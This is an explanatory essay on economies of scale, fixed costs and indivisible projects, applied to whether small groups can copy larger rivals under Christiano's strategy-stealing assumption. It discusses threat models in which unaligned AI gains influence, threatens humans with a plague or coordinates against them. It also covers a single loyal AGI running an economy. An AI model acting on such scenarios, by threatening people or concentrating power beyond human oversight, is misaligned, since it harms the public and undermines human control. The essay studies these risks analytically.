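# Minimum efficient scale and indivisible projects as barriers to copying a larger rival's strategy

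## The copying argument and where size enters it

Some projects work only when they are large. A chip fabrication plant, a ship canal or the training run behind a leading AI model requires a great deal of money before it yields anything, and spending half as much does not produce half the result. Economists have a few related terms for this. The *minimum efficient scale* of an activity is the smallest output at which its average cost is at or near its minimum. An input or project is *indivisible* if it comes only in whole units. The *minimum viable size* is the smallest size at which a project works at all, whatever its cost per unit. Any of these can keep a small competitor from doing what a large one does.

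Minimum efficient scale and indivisible projects also bear on an argument about advanced AI, which holds that a group can keep its share of influence over the future by copying a more successful rival's strategy, scaled to its own resources. For example, a group with 5% of the world's resources would run a 5% version of the best strategy anyone has found and end up with 5% of the influence. The argument may fail if the best strategy can't be scaled down that far.

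### The strategy-stealing assumption

The underlying worry is that people could lose their influence without any AI system rebelling. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could gradually replace human labour and cognition in the economy, culture and the state. People would then lose explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, and the implicit influence they have because institutions need their participation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues think that *aligning* each AI system, or making it do what its designers intend, would not be enough to prevent this.

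Sceptics of the worry can illustrate their answer with two companies that start with equal power. The owners of company A tell their AI to gather as much power as it can and do not mind who ends up holding it. The owners of company B also want power, but they want to stay in charge. If B's AI is aligned, it can do everything that A's AI does and defer to the owners only on how to use the proceeds. To stay in charge, B has to support some humans but give up little else, so it should keep roughly its half of the power. This argument is reasonable for companies that start equal, but most people have far less power than a large AI company.

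Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, stated the general form of this answer in 2019 and called it the *strategy-stealing assumption*. Suppose that an unaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those of the people around it, controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. Humans might then hope to decide how at least 99% of the universe's resources are used, on average. This hope rests on the claim that for any strategy the AI could use to gain influence, a "similarly-sized" group of humans has an analogous one that gains about as much *flexible influence*. Flexible influence, such as money or computing power, is control over the future that people can decide how to use later. Humans need this flexibility because they do not yet know what they want in the long run, unlike an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips.

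Christiano's main reason for taking the claim seriously is that most ways of gathering resources work the same for everyone. An aligned AI can make the same investments as an unaligned one, and the only difference is who receives the money. Christiano treated the assumption as a good enough approximation to reason from, though not strictly true, and then looked for cases where it fails.

The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory and is misleading, because nobody steals anything or watches what the other side does. In many symmetric two-player games, one can prove that the second player has no guaranteed win, because if the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make a harmless opening move and then follow that strategy. Similarly, Christiano assumes only that an equally good strategy exists for the human group, not that the group will find it soon enough.

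### Taylor's theorems

The mathematics behind the 99-to-1 hope comes from an earlier result by Jessica Taylor about *symmetric unit-sum games*. The set-up is simple:

- There are n players, and each picks an action from the same menu.
- The outcome may also depend on some fact X about the world that the players do not know.
- Each player receives a share of a prize. No share is negative and the shares add up to 1, which is the "unit-sum" part.
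- The rules treat all players alike. If two players swap actions, they swap shares. This is the "symmetric" part.

A *coalition* is a set of players who choose their actions together, possibly at random. The number of players in a coalition represents its resources.

Taylor's Theorem 2 applies to any coalition that contains at least (k−1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than 1. If the coalition knows the other coalitions' policies, it has a policy that gives it at least (k−1)/k of the prize on average, whatever X turns out to be. The case of 99% against 1% is k = 100.

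All the later problems with size arise from this proof. The opponents are grouped into one small coalition, which has at most 1/k of the players. The large coalition divides itself into k−1 groups, each exactly as big as the small coalition. Any players left over can do anything. Each group draws its actions from the same probability distribution as the small coalition, independently of the other groups. The game's rules are the same for every player, so these k groups of equal size, all playing the same way, expect equal shares. Since the shares cannot add up to more than 1, the small coalition expects at most 1/k, and the large coalition gets the rest.

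The large coalition needs no better coordination than its opponent to do this, because only the players within each group have to act together. But it must know how its opponent chooses, and Taylor pointed out that in practice a small coalition will probably find it easier to spy on a large one than a large one will to spy on it. She also noted that, outside the model, what an actor should do depends on its position and what it owns. "The same action" therefore has to mean something like the same way of turning one's circumstances into a plan, and it is not obvious how to copy that.

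In every step of the proof, the large coalition copies the small one. For example, a coalition of 99 can act as 99 coalitions of one. A coalition of one cannot copy a coalition of 99, and the theorem contains no substitute for copying.

For any number of players and any fraction, however small, Taylor constructs a symmetric unit-sum game in which every majority coalition can hold the minority's expected share to that fraction or less (Theorem 1).

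In one version, a hundred players each name a number from a menu of a hundred. Those who name the most popular number split the prize evenly, and everyone else gets nothing. A coalition of sixty players picks a number at random and all its members name it, which guarantees that it is the most popular. Each of the forty outsiders has a one in a hundred chance of naming the same number, and one who does gets at most one sixty-first of the prize. Together, the outsiders therefore expect less than 0.7% of the prize, although their proportional share would be 40%. With a long enough menu, their expected share can be made as close to zero as one likes.

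In this game, the forty outsiders know what the sixty are doing and can copy it by drawing a number and naming it forty times. That gives them a one in a hundred chance of sharing the prize with everyone else, which is worth 0.4% of the prize. Their copy is two-thirds the size of the winning strategy but earns well under a hundredth as much.

### Whole copies and leftovers

Theorem 2 guarantees a coalition with 60% of the players only half of the prize, because 60% is between 1/2 and 2/3. A counterexample that appeared soon after the theorem shows that this guarantee cannot be raised to 60% of the prize.

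Five players each choose red or blue. Those who chose the less popular colour win, everyone else pays 1, and the winners split the total. Two players form a coalition, and one chooses red while the other chooses blue. What can the other three do?

- If all three choose blue, there are four blue players and one red. The red player collects 4, the pair is up 3 overall, and the three are down 3.
- If they choose two blue and one red, the three blue players pay 1 each and the two red players collect 1.5 each. The pair is up 0.5 and the three are down 0.5.

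Swapping the colours changes nothing, so losing 0.5 is the best the three can do. Adding 1 to every player's result and dividing by 5 turns this into a unit-sum game, in which the three hold exactly half of the prize with 60% of the players. Larger versions, with more colours and more players, also meet the bound of Theorem 2 exactly, and a coalition with just under two thirds of the players still cannot guarantee itself more than half of the prize.

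The majority loses here because three is not a multiple of two. It can form one copy of the pair, which leaves one player without a partner. In the same game with seven players, a coalition of four wins because it makes two complete pairs, even though four sevenths is a smaller majority than three fifths. So indivisibility can hurt a coalition even when it copies a smaller rival, as the theorem allows. A coalition 99 times the size of its rival loses nothing, and any coalition many times the size of its rival loses little. A coalition smaller than its rival cannot form even one complete copy.

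### Resources, influence and returns to size

Extending this from games to projects requires a few definitions. A group's *resources*, written r, are whatever it can use to gain influence, such as money, computing power, land and people's time. I(r) is the *influence* a group gains by running a given strategy with resources r. A group's *share* is its influence divided by all groups' total influence, so a group can lose share without losing influence if other groups gain influence.

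A strategy has *constant returns* if multiplying the resources multiplies the influence by the same factor:

I(kr) = kI(r)

When k is less than 1, this equation describes *proportional copying*, in which a group runs a rival's strategy with a fraction k of its resources and gets the same fraction of its result. If every group runs the same constant-returns strategy, each group's share of influence equals its share of resources, and the copying argument holds for groups of any size. A strategy has *increasing returns* if the smaller copy gets less than a fraction k of the result, so I(kr) is less than kI(r) whenever k is less than 1.

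The most common source of increasing returns is a *fixed cost*, which does not depend on how much is produced. A newspaper pays its reporters the same whether it prints a thousand copies or a million. Fixed costs differ from *sunk costs*, which cannot be recovered once paid. A company that buys an office tower has a large fixed cost but can resell the tower, while the money it spends drilling a test well that finds nothing is gone. The distinction matters to a small group because it must raise enough to cover the fixed costs before it can enter at all, but loses only the sunk costs if the attempt fails.

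Suppose a strategy has a fixed cost F, and every unit of resources beyond F yields a units of influence. Then r units of resources yield influence I(r) = a(r − F) when r exceeds F, and zero otherwise. A copy at a fraction k of the size has the same fixed cost but only kr in resources. When kr exceeds F, the copy yields a(kr − F), which is aF(1 − k) less than the proportional result, ka(r − F). This shortfall grows as k falls. When kr is no larger than F, the copy yields nothing.

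Suppose three groups hold 60, 35 and 5 units of resources. Each unit normally yields one unit of influence. A group can also undertake a project that requires 10 units, after which each unit it has left yields two units of influence.

| Holding | Influence without the project | Influence with the project available | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 100 | 64.5% |
| 35 | 35 | 50 | 32.3% |
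| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.2% |

The smallest group has lost more than a third of its share, although it has exactly as much influence as before. Under proportional copying, it would have spent a twelfth of what the largest group spent, received a twelfth of the largest group's 100, and kept its 5%. It could not do this because the project cannot be built at a twelfth of its size. The middle group built the project, but its share still fell from 35% to 32.3% because the same fixed cost used a larger fraction of its budget than of the largest group's.

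A group can also have enough to fund the project and still lose influence by doing so. A group with 15 could spend the 10, but it would end up with 10 units of influence instead of the 15 it would have had without the project. Only groups with more than 20 gain from it. If the groups can reinvest their gains while the project still requires 10, a second round leaves them with 180, 80 and 5, which gives the smallest group a 1.9% share.

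None of this contradicts the strategy-stealing assumption. In the example, any group with 60 can do whatever any other group with 60 can do, and the same is true of groups with 5. The assumption compares groups of similar size, while proportional copying compares a group with a smaller version of itself, so either can hold without the other. The difference hardly matters in Christiano's case, because the humans are the larger party and can divide themselves into groups as small as the AI. It matters when someone uses the assumption to reassure a single person, a small company or a poor country about a much larger rival. Christiano did notice the asymmetry for one kind of plan, working mainly with people who share one's values. He wrote that a majority can copy this plan from a minority, but a minority cannot copy it from a majority.

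### What Christiano's list leaves out

Christiano listed eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. He thought the most important was that people may learn to build smart AI without learning to align it, which would leave the best strategy open only to those who want whatever the AI wants. Others involve threats. For example, an AI that does not need a living biosphere can threaten to release a plague, and humans cannot make the same threat. The AI may also put a larger share of its resources into long-run influence. If it puts in everything and humans put in only a tenth, the AI's 1% of resources could become about 10% of the influence. Much of the criticism since then has targeted the requirement that the shares add up to a fixed total, since wars and threats can shrink that total.

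Economies of scale as such are not among the eleven failures. The ninth, on coordination, comes closest. Unaligned AIs might have goals that are easy to state and merge, so that those holding 1% of the world's resources form a single, highly efficient coalition, while humans quarrel and fail to form the 99 coalitions that would match it. Christiano observed that the efficiency gains available to a large coalition limit the damage. This presupposes that there are economies of scale. In the example above, twelve groups with 5 each would have 60 between them and could build the project if they could pool their holdings and trust one another with the result. Size is therefore a problem for small groups to the extent that they cannot combine.

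Christiano thought that people who want flexible influence have tolerable ways to pool their resources. For example, small holders could enter a lottery, each staking what they have for a chance to control the whole pool. He credits the point about coordination to Wei Dai, who has written separately about AI and economies of scale.

### The case for a barrier

The claim that a group's size prevents it from copying a larger rival, and so reduces the group's share of influence, depends on five premises. If the first three are true, the group lacks something worth having. The last two rule out ways to work around that lack. The argument fails for a given group and strategy if any premise is false.

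1. **Some strategies have a minimum size, or cost far more per unit when small.** In the example, the project costs 10 for everyone. A real strategy might shrink more gracefully, with a half-size version that does nearly half the work.

2. **The group is below that size.** The *threshold* is the amount of resources a group must hold to run the strategy. A threshold is absolute if technology sets it, as when a bridge has to reach the far bank. It is relative if it depends on what rivals spend, as in a race where only the front runners win anything. A group that grows may pass an absolute threshold. A relative one can move away from it as it grows.

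3. **The strategy yields more influence per unit of resources than anything the group can do at its own size.** The group with 60 gets 1.67 units of influence for each unit it holds, and the group with 5 gets 1. If the small group had some niche of its own that also paid 1.67, it could ignore the project and keep its share. Plenty of large undertakings are impressive and pay badly, so the existence of a threshold does not establish this premise.

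4. **No cheaper version arrives in time.** Prices fall, and what only the largest group can afford this year may be within reach of the others later. "In time" means before the early builders have turned their head start into influence that latecomers cannot win back. How long that takes will differ from one strategy to another.

5. **Neither renting nor gambling gives an equal expected share.** A group that cannot build the project might pay the owner for the use of it, or stake its holdings on a chance of becoming large enough to build. An *expected share* is the average over all the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For the group with 5, the premise says that no rental contract and no bet on offer brings this average back up to 5%.

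## Fixed costs and minimum efficient scale

The argument for a barrier assumes that some strategies have a minimum size or cost far more per unit when small. Economists have spent most of a century trying to measure this extra cost for ordinary goods. In the simplest explanation, it comes from a fixed cost alone.

### Average cost

Suppose a firm pays a fixed cost F before it can produce anything, and then c for each unit. Making q units costs

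C(q) = F + cq

Dividing by q gives the *average cost*, or cost per unit:

C(q)/q = F/q + c

Every firm pays the same c. The other term, F/q, is the fixed cost per unit, which falls as output grows.

If a drug costs $90 million to develop and $1 a pill to make, a firm that makes 900 million pills spends $1.10 per pill, including 10 cents for development. A copier that makes 9 million pills spends $11 per pill, including $10 for development. In total, the copier spends $99 million and its rival $990 million, so the copier needs 10% of its rival's budget to make 1% as many pills. A copier with only 1% of that budget, or $9.9 million, can't finish developing the drug.

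Because F/q falls whenever q rises, the average cost curve has no lowest point, and a firm of any size would have a lower average cost if it were larger. Minimum efficient scale therefore has to be defined as the output at which average cost comes within a chosen margin of c. For a margin of 5%, F/q must be no more than 0.05c, so q must be at least 20F/c, or 1.8 billion pills. A 10% margin gives 900 million pills and a 1% margin gives 9 billion. The result varies tenfold across these margins, and nothing about the drug determines which one is right.

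A figure for minimum efficient scale is therefore not much use without knowing how much costs rise below it. A shortfall hardly matters when it is small but is ruinous when it is very large. With the 5% margin, a firm at half the minimum efficient scale pays $1.10 a pill instead of $1.05, which is less than 5% more. At a tenth of the scale it pays $1.50, and at a hundredth it pays $6.

Many real cost curves flatten out. Joe S. Bain, the economist who did most of the early measurement, explained why in his encyclopedia article *Economies of Scale*. Specialised machines and managers come only in certain capacities, and a small plant can't keep them all busy. Suppose one machine fills 100 bottles a minute and another labels 150. A plant with one of each leaves the labeller idle a third of the time. A plant with three fillers and two labellers makes 300 bottles a minute and keeps every machine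 fully busy. A larger plant can only duplicate this arrangement, so unit cost stops falling. Bain concluded that if every input were perfectly divisible, large plants would have no advantage.

### The six-tenths rule

Engineers often have to price a plant before anyone has designed it. They start from the known cost of a similar plant and adjust for size with a power law:

K = bYⁿ

The cost K of a plant with capacity Y can be estimated as K = bY^n, where b and n are constants. If n were 1, cost would be proportional to capacity, but the usual rule of thumb, the *six-tenths rule*, sets n at 0.6. The cost per unit of capacity is then proportional to Y^(−0.4). A plant with one-hundredth of the capacity therefore costs about 6.3% as much in total, or about 6.3 times (100^0.4) as much per unit of capacity.

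Phung (1987) explained the physical basis of the rule in *Theory and Evidence for Using the Economy-of-Scale Law in Power Plant Economics*, written for the US Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The cost of a tank or boiler depends roughly on its surface area, which determines how much metal it needs, while its capacity depends on its volume. Doubling the volume of a tank without changing its shape increases its surface area by only 59%. Geometry alone would make the exponent n equal to two-thirds, close to the engineers' figure.

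Unlike a fixed cost, a power law creates no threshold, because any sum buys some capacity. But a small budget buys disproportionately little. With an exponent n of 0.6, a copier with 1% of its rival's money gets about 0.05% of its rival's capacity.

The figure of 6.3 illustrates the formula and is not an estimate for any particular plant. Phung collected exponents from 0.52 for centrifugal pumps to 0.85 for furnaces and boilers. For whole power stations of 400 to 1,000 megawatts, most engineering studies put n at 0.7 to 0.9 for coal and 0.4 to 0.6 for nuclear. If these exponents held down to a hundredth of the size, the small plant would cost 1.6 times as much per unit at n = 0.9 and 16 times as much at n = 0.4.

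There is also little reason to think they hold that far. The studies cover plants that differ in size by a factor of 2.5, and Phung doubted that one exponent could describe even the range from 100 to 1,300 megawatts. Very large equipment runs into the limits of materials and fabrication. The simple rule also underestimates the cost of small plants, because it omits costs that do not shrink with plant size.

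The exponent also depends on which costs one counts. In Phung's example, a utility hears that an 800-megawatt plant would cost $1,500 per kilowatt and a 1,200-megawatt plant $1,300. These prices imply an exponent of 0.65. If $200 of each price pays for regulation and the owner's own expenses, the exponent for the rest is 0.59. If the larger plant took longer to build, and interest and delays added $200 per kilowatt to its cost, both plants would cost $1,500 per kilowatt and the larger one would have no cost advantage.

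American nuclear plants grew beyond 1,000 megawatts in the 1970s, while regulation tightened and interest rates rose. Engineers who added up component prices still found large economies of scale, but most economists who studied the final costs found only slight ones for nuclear plants and little or none for coal plants.

### How economists measure it

The engineers' method works out what inputs each step of production needs at different plant sizes, then prices them. It can estimate the cost of a plant larger than any in existence, built with current technology. But it includes only the costs an engineer thinks to include, and it tends to miss those of management, selling and delay.

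The alternative is to collect the actual costs of many firms and plot them against size. Smith (1955) reviewed the results of both methods in *Survey of the Empirical Evidence on Economies of Scale* and found the conclusions they could support "indefinite and disappointing". Statistical studies mix old plants with new ones, so the effects of technology on cost look like the effects of size. Most also assume that every plant runs at its best rate of output. Firms that make several products use their own rules to divide shared costs among them, so the cost of any one product is hard to compare across firms.

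Large and small firms also rarely sell exactly the same product. Smith cited a survey of American tyre makers, published in 1947, in which the four largest spent 65 cents (69%) more per tyre on selling and administration than ten smaller firms did. Some of the money went on advertising, including a sponsored programme called the "Firestone Hour", and a well-known tyre is a different product from an unknown one. The extra spending is a true cost of size if a firm has to advertise to become large, but if advertising is merely more profitable once a firm is large, the comparison isn't evidence about how size affects costs. The cost figures don't show which is the case.

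Stigler (1958), in *The Economies of Scale*, used the *survivor test*, which doesn't require cost figures. The test sorts an industry's firms into classes by size and compares each class's share of total output at two dates. If a class loses share, its size is probably inefficient. Stigler reasoned that "the competition between different sizes of firms sifts out the more efficient enterprises" (quoted in Tellusant's *Diseconomies of Scale*).

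The survivor test reflects every cost that affects whether a firm lasts, including those engineers and accountants miss. It also reflects advantages unrelated to efficiency, such as political favours or the power to squeeze suppliers. The economic historian Jeremy Atack cautioned that its estimates are only descriptive. They can show that small firms are losing ground, but not how much higher their unit costs are.

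The survivor test and engineering estimates sometimes agree. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Robert Rogers applied the survivor test to integrated steel mills, and his results were consistent with an earlier engineering estimate of 6 million tons a year.

Of these methods, the survivor test is the most relevant to copying because it identifies which sizes of firm keep their market share. However, it follows classes of firms, which Giordano (2003), in *Using the Survivor Technique to Estimate Returns to Scale*, distinguished from following individual firms. A size class's stable share therefore doesn't show that an individual group of that size can keep its own. Small restaurants, for example, can keep their share of the market for decades while most of them close and new ones replace them.

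### Bain's twenty industries

Bain published the best-known set of estimates in his 1956 book *Barriers to New Competition*. He asked managers in 20 American manufacturing industries how large an efficient plant had to be, and compared the answers with each industry's total capacity in about 1951. The estimates vary enormously:

| Industry | Smallest efficient plant, as a share of national capacity |
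|---|---|
| Fresh meat packing | 0.02% to 0.2% |
| Flour milling | 0.1% to 0.5% |
| Tractors | 10% to 15% |
| Typewriters | 10% to 30% |

The country had room for at least 500 efficient meat-packing plants but at most ten efficient typewriter plants, and perhaps only three. Economies of scale were generally slight in industries that processed farm products or minerals and larger in those that made mechanical devices.

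Bain also found that plants between a quarter and half of the efficient size had significantly higher costs in only about 40% of the industries. Combining the two findings, he judged that economies of scale at the plant level were very important in two industries, moderately important in five and relatively unimportant in nine. He could not classify the other four with confidence.

Owning several plants helped even less. Bain had data for 12 industries and found no advantage in half of them and a saving of 2% to 4% in the rest. Yet many leading firms were four or five times as large as efficiency required, and some were more than twenty times as large. Plants too small to be efficient still made 10% to 30% of a typical industry's output.

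Bain relied on what managers told him, his sample is small, and the data are 75 years old, but later work has pointed the same way. F. M. Scherer and David Ross reviewed the literature in their 1990 textbook *Industrial Market Structure and Economic Performance*. According to a summary in *Efficient Size and Firm Concentration* (2005), they found that firms over a wide range of sizes are about equally efficient, and tentatively concluded that American manufacturing is considerably more concentrated than economies of scale require. Very high concentration is also uncommon. In 42 of 889 American industries, the four largest firms have at least 80% of the market, according to ITIF's *Still Insignificant* (2025), a think-tank report that disputes claims of rising concentration.

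If leading firms are much larger than they need to be to minimize unit cost, something else must explain their size, perhaps market power, brands, patents or an early start. Their extra size also means that, in many of the industries Bain studied, a firm a quarter or a fifth as large as the leader could have made the product about as cheaply. The premise that small copies cost far more is false for copies of that size in such industries, though it may hold for much smaller ones.

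But these percentages are shares of a whole industry, so they show how many efficient plants it has room for, not who can afford to build one. A mill with 0.1% of America's flour capacity is small for the industry but costs far more than a family could afford. Transport costs also divide a national market into regional ones. In six of Bain's industries, an efficient plant would have supplied more than a quarter of the smallest regional market.

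Small countries have the same problem. Bain found that efficient plants are about as large in other industrial countries as in the United States, although the markets are smaller. In a country with a tenth of America's demand for tractors, one efficient plant would have 100% to 150% of the capacity needed to supply the whole market. The country would have to export some of the tractors, accept higher costs or buy from abroad.

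### Is scale a barrier to entry?

Economists disagree about whether economies of scale count as a *barrier to entry*. The disagreement is partly about how to define the term, but it affects which facts seem relevant.

Bain defined a barrier to entry as the extent to which established firms can, in the long run, keep their prices above the lowest average cost without attracting new firms. Economies of scale can create such a barrier. If a new plant must be large to be efficient, its output may push the price down so far that the plant never covers its costs. Firms that foresee this will stay out, so the established firms can keep charging more than their costs.

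Stigler defined a barrier as a cost that a new firm must bear but established firms do not. By this definition, economies of scale are not a barrier if all firms have access to the same technology. In the earlier example, a new firm must spend $90 million before it can sell the drug, but so did the firm that already sells it.

American courts have used both definitions. *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis* (McAfee and Mialon, 2004) describes a 1984 case involving AT&T in which the court treated the need for a large capital outlay as an important barrier. Two years later, another court used Stigler's definition and found no barriers in the insurance industry.

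*Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry* (Schmalensee, 2004) gives a simple model in which the two definitions give different answers. If the model is scaled so that a single firm with no running costs takes in $250 million, two equal firms would take in about $111 million each, because competition lowers the price and they split the sales. Suppose entry costs $150 million, which a firm can't recover. The established firm has paid this and is $100 million ahead. A newcomer would pay the same and lose $39 million, so it stays out. Stigler would find no barrier, since both firms face the same entry cost, even though the established firm is safe from entry.

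A fixed cost deters entry only if it is sunk. If the newcomer could resell its plant at full price, it could enter, undercut the established firm for a while and leave with its money. Schmalensee therefore argued that the right measure is the cost an entrant would have to sink, not what the established firm once paid.

Economies of scale can deter entry on their own if the sunk cost is large enough compared with the market. McAfee and Mialon think that such economies deter entry only in combination with something else, such as the trouble customers have in switching supplier. They object to Bain's reasoning on the grounds that an established firm may reduce its output when a rival arrives, leaving room for both. In Schmalensee's model, however, the established firm cuts its output by a third and the newcomer still loses money.

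McAfee and Mialon also distinguish costs that put newcomers at a permanent disadvantage from costs that only delay them. They class economies of scale as a cause of delay, partly because established firms must eventually replace their own plants. A delay may not matter in a long-run economic analysis, but it could be decisive for a group whose rival is using the time to gain influence.

Stigler's definition is the less useful one for the question of copying because it tests whether everyone faces the same costs. A firm can face the same costs as its rival and still be unable to pay them. The $90 million is 9% of one firm's budget and nine times another's entire budget. McAfee and Mialon respond to such concerns by arguing that most firms can raise a large sum if entry would be profitable. That may be true of firms with good access to lenders, but the lenders will want a share of the proceeds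 and perhaps some control.

### How much profit scale can protect

In *Economies of scale and barriers to entry* (1980), Schmalensee derived an upper bound on the extra profit, beyond a normal return on investment, that an established firm can earn if economies of scale protect it from new competitors. The present value of that profit is no greater than the capital cost of one firm of minimum efficient scale.

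Suppose the demand curve is a straight line, so that each additional unit on the market lowers the price by s. An efficient plant makes m units at an average cost of a, made up of a running cost of v and a capital cost of a − v. The established firm makes Q units at the same average cost and sells them at a price p.

1. A new plant would lower the price from p to p − sm. Entry is unattractive only if this new price is no higher than a. The established firm's margin, p − a, can therefore be at most sm, and its extra profit, (p − a)Q, can be at most smQ.

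2. The newcomer must also believe that the established firm would go on making Q units. The established firm has already paid for its plants, so it will do this only if its last unit brings in at least v. That unit sells for at most a after entry, but it also lowers the price of everything else the firm sells, which costs the firm sQ. So a − sQ must be at least v, and sQ can be at most a − v.

3. Putting these together, the extra profit is at most m(a − v), which is what the capital for one efficient plant costs over the same period.

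The bound is strict when efficient plants are small compared with the market. For example, suppose an efficient plant costs $500 million and a firm that supplies the whole market owns twenty of them. The firm's plants cost $10 billion, but economies of scale can protect extra profits worth at most $500 million, or 5% of that cost. If the firm earns much more, it has some other protection. The bound is much looser when one efficient plant would supply most of the market. It assumes a uniform product and a cost curve that flattens at a size an entrant could choose. It does not cover industries in which firms keep raising the cost of entry by outspending one another on research.

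A limit on a firm's profit does not necessarily limit its influence. A firm with $10 billion of plants that earns only a normal return still decides where to locate them, whom to employ and which customers to serve first in a shortage. In the drug example, the large firm could sell pills at $1.10 and make no extra profit, and the copier with costs of $11 would still have no customers. If the drug were important enough, being its only maker would give the firm a great deal of influence that does not appear in its accounts.

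However, the copying argument is mainly about flexible influence, and money is the most flexible kind. If the industry pays only a normal return, a group that can't enter it can earn the same return elsewhere and keep its share of the world's wealth. The bound therefore counts against the premise that the large strategy yields more influence per unit of resources than anything a small group can do. That premise is mostly false when efficient plants are small relative to the market and influence means money. It could still be true of a project so large that the world has room for only one or two, or one whose owner gains something money can't buy, such as military superiority.

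### The upper end of the cost curve

So far, nothing in these cost curves prevents the largest firm from growing until it has absorbed all its rivals. The economist Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why one big firm does not carry out all production. The usual answer is that large organisations are hard to run. Instructions pass through more layers, managers know less about what happens below them, and employees pursue their own interests at the firm's expense. These problems raise the average cost of very large firms, and economists call the added costs *diseconomies of scale*.

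There is little evidence for diseconomies of scale. Canback, in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, argued that firms would be much larger without them, and noted that no American business had more than a million employees or ten levels of hierarchy at the time of his research. Walmart has since grown to about two million employees. Bain found no firm or systematic evidence of diseconomies in his 20 industries. Some of the largest firms did have higher costs than somewhat smaller ones, but for reasons that seemed unrelated to their size.

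Adding a coordination cost to the drug example shows what is at stake. Let total cost include a further term gq², so that coordination becomes more expensive faster than output grows:

C(q)/q = F/q + c + gq

This curve is lowest where q equals the square root of F/g. The table uses a value of g that puts this minimum at 900 million pills.

| Pills made | Cost per pill with coordination costs | Cost per pill without them |
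|---|---|---|
| 9 million | $11.00 | $11.00 |
| 450 million | $1.25 | $1.20 |
| 900 million | $1.20 | $1.10 |
| 1.8 billion | $1.25 | $1.05 |

The firm that makes 450 million pills can match the cost per pill of a rival four times its size when there are coordination costs, but pays 14% more per pill than that rival when there are none. The smallest firm pays $11 per pill in either case. Coordination costs therefore protect middle-sized groups from the largest ones, but don't help very small groups.

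AI might remove this protection. Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, considered a company run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. All the workers would be AIs that try to do what the chief executive wants. Wei Dai thinks that most coordination costs arise because people in an organisation have different goals. They hide information, so others have to monitor them, and they compete for credit. Copies of one AI with the same goals could ask one another for the truth. Companies would then have much less reason to stop growing, and it might be most efficient for one AGI to run the whole economy.

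The argument in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* extends to countries. A government that anticipated these economies of scale could nationalise its productive resources and put one AGI, perhaps loyal to a single leader, in charge of them. It might then outcompete any country that refused to do the same. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom had similarly observed that an AI system with perfectly loyal parts would avoid many of the inefficiencies of large human enterprises.

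Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found the argument compelling for human-level AI that does what its owner intends, though he raised several doubts in the comments on the post. In his experience of large companies, people's goals mostly matched the company's, but the company's plan was too large and complicated for anyone to understand easily. Loyal AIs might have the same problem. Wei Dai answered with the economist Robin Hanson's idea that a merged company can let each division run as if it were independent and intervene only where coordination clearly helps. It should then do at least as well as the separate firms would have. Shah replied that if each division becomes a monopoly within its field, the company has nothing to compare it with and may not notice when it performs badly. He later agreed that conflicts of interest are the larger problem. Wei Dai remained somewhat unsure, because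 Hanson had said that even perfectly shared values are compatible with poor coordination.

Shah also noted that the argument does not apply in the same way if specialised systems do most of the work. Eric Drexler, a researcher on future technologies, has proposed that advanced AI will consist of many services, each built for a particular task. Services with different aims would have conflicts of interest much as people do. Wei Dai accepted this, but took it as a reason to expect competition to favour a single general system. That follows only if a general system saves more on coordination than it loses by giving up specialisation. An economy of specialised systems might be better at each task, or easier to build.

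An economy run by copies of one AI would also be a monoculture. The copies would share blind spots, so a flaw that made one fail could make them all fail at once, and an attacker who found a way into one could get into the rest. They might also try fewer new ideas than many independent firms would. These problems grow with the system, as coordination costs do, and could eventually stop it from growing. Nobody knows how large they are, so it is disputed whether the upper limit on size would disappear or only move.

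There are political limits as well. Shah noted that monopolies often want to merge already, but that the law prevents them. Wei Dai thought that competition between countries would weaken such laws, since countries that kept them would grow more slowly and lose bargaining power. Shah was not persuaded, because a less efficient country does not go out of business, and voters may care about other things. Wei Dai recalled that many people in the West favoured central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to outperform theirs. He acknowledged that this example was also a reason to be wary of predicting the future from economic theory.

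Even if Wei Dai is right about coordination costs, the result depends on who has the AI. If many groups have equally capable systems, each can reorganise itself in the same way, and none gains a lead from the method alone. The largest groups would still benefit most, because coordination costs held them back most. But small groups could benefit too if AI made it easier for them to combine. Wei Dai earlier suggested that AIs with different goals might cooperate easily by merging those goals into one. Merging goals is harder than running a company of identical copies, since the groups must first agree on how to divide the gains.

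## Indivisible projects and minimum viable size

With a tenth of its rival's budget, the copier in the drug example sells expensive pills, but with a hundredth, it runs out of money before it has a drug to sell. Both outcomes result from economies of scale in the broad sense, though they are different problems for a small group. The group can decide whether a small version that works is worth its higher cost per unit, but it gets nothing from a project that is below its minimum viable size.

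The table compares proportional copying with the engineers' six-tenths rule, under which cost rises as capacity to the power of 0.6, and with a project that comes only in the size the rival built.

| Copier's budget, as a share of its rival's | Proportional copying | Six-tenths rule | Indivisible project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 31% | 0 |
| 10% | 10% | 2.2% | 0 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.05% | 0 |

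A group with 1% of its rival's budget does about equally badly under the six-tenths rule and with an indivisible project. The difference is largest for a group with half the budget, which gets almost a third of the rival's result under the six-tenths rule and nothing from the indivisible project.

### Why some things have a minimum size

The clearest physical case is *critical mass*. A nuclear explosion needs a chain reaction, in which the neutrons from each splitting atom split at least one more. Some neutrons escape through the surface of the metal before they hit anything. A small lump has a lot of surface for its volume, so too many escape and the reaction dies out. A bare sphere of uranium-235 must weigh about 50 kilograms to sustain the reaction, and one of plutonium-239 about 10 kilograms. A bare sphere with half the required mass would produce no nuclear explosion at all.

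In a chain reaction, each generation of neutrons produces the next, so if each is slightly smaller than the last, the reaction soon dies out. Nothing compounds this way in a tank, so the same relation between surface and volume only makes a small tank somewhat more expensive per unit of capacity.

Even this minimum depends on technology. A shell that reflects neutrons back into the metal lowers the critical mass, and so does squeezing the metal. Doubling the metal's density cuts the critical mass to a quarter. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki used about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

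Other minimum sizes are logical and would exist under any laws of physics. A bridge has to reach the far bank to connect two places, so half a span carries no traffic. But only the length is indivisible. A group with a small budget can build one lane instead of six, build a footbridge, or cross where the river is narrow.

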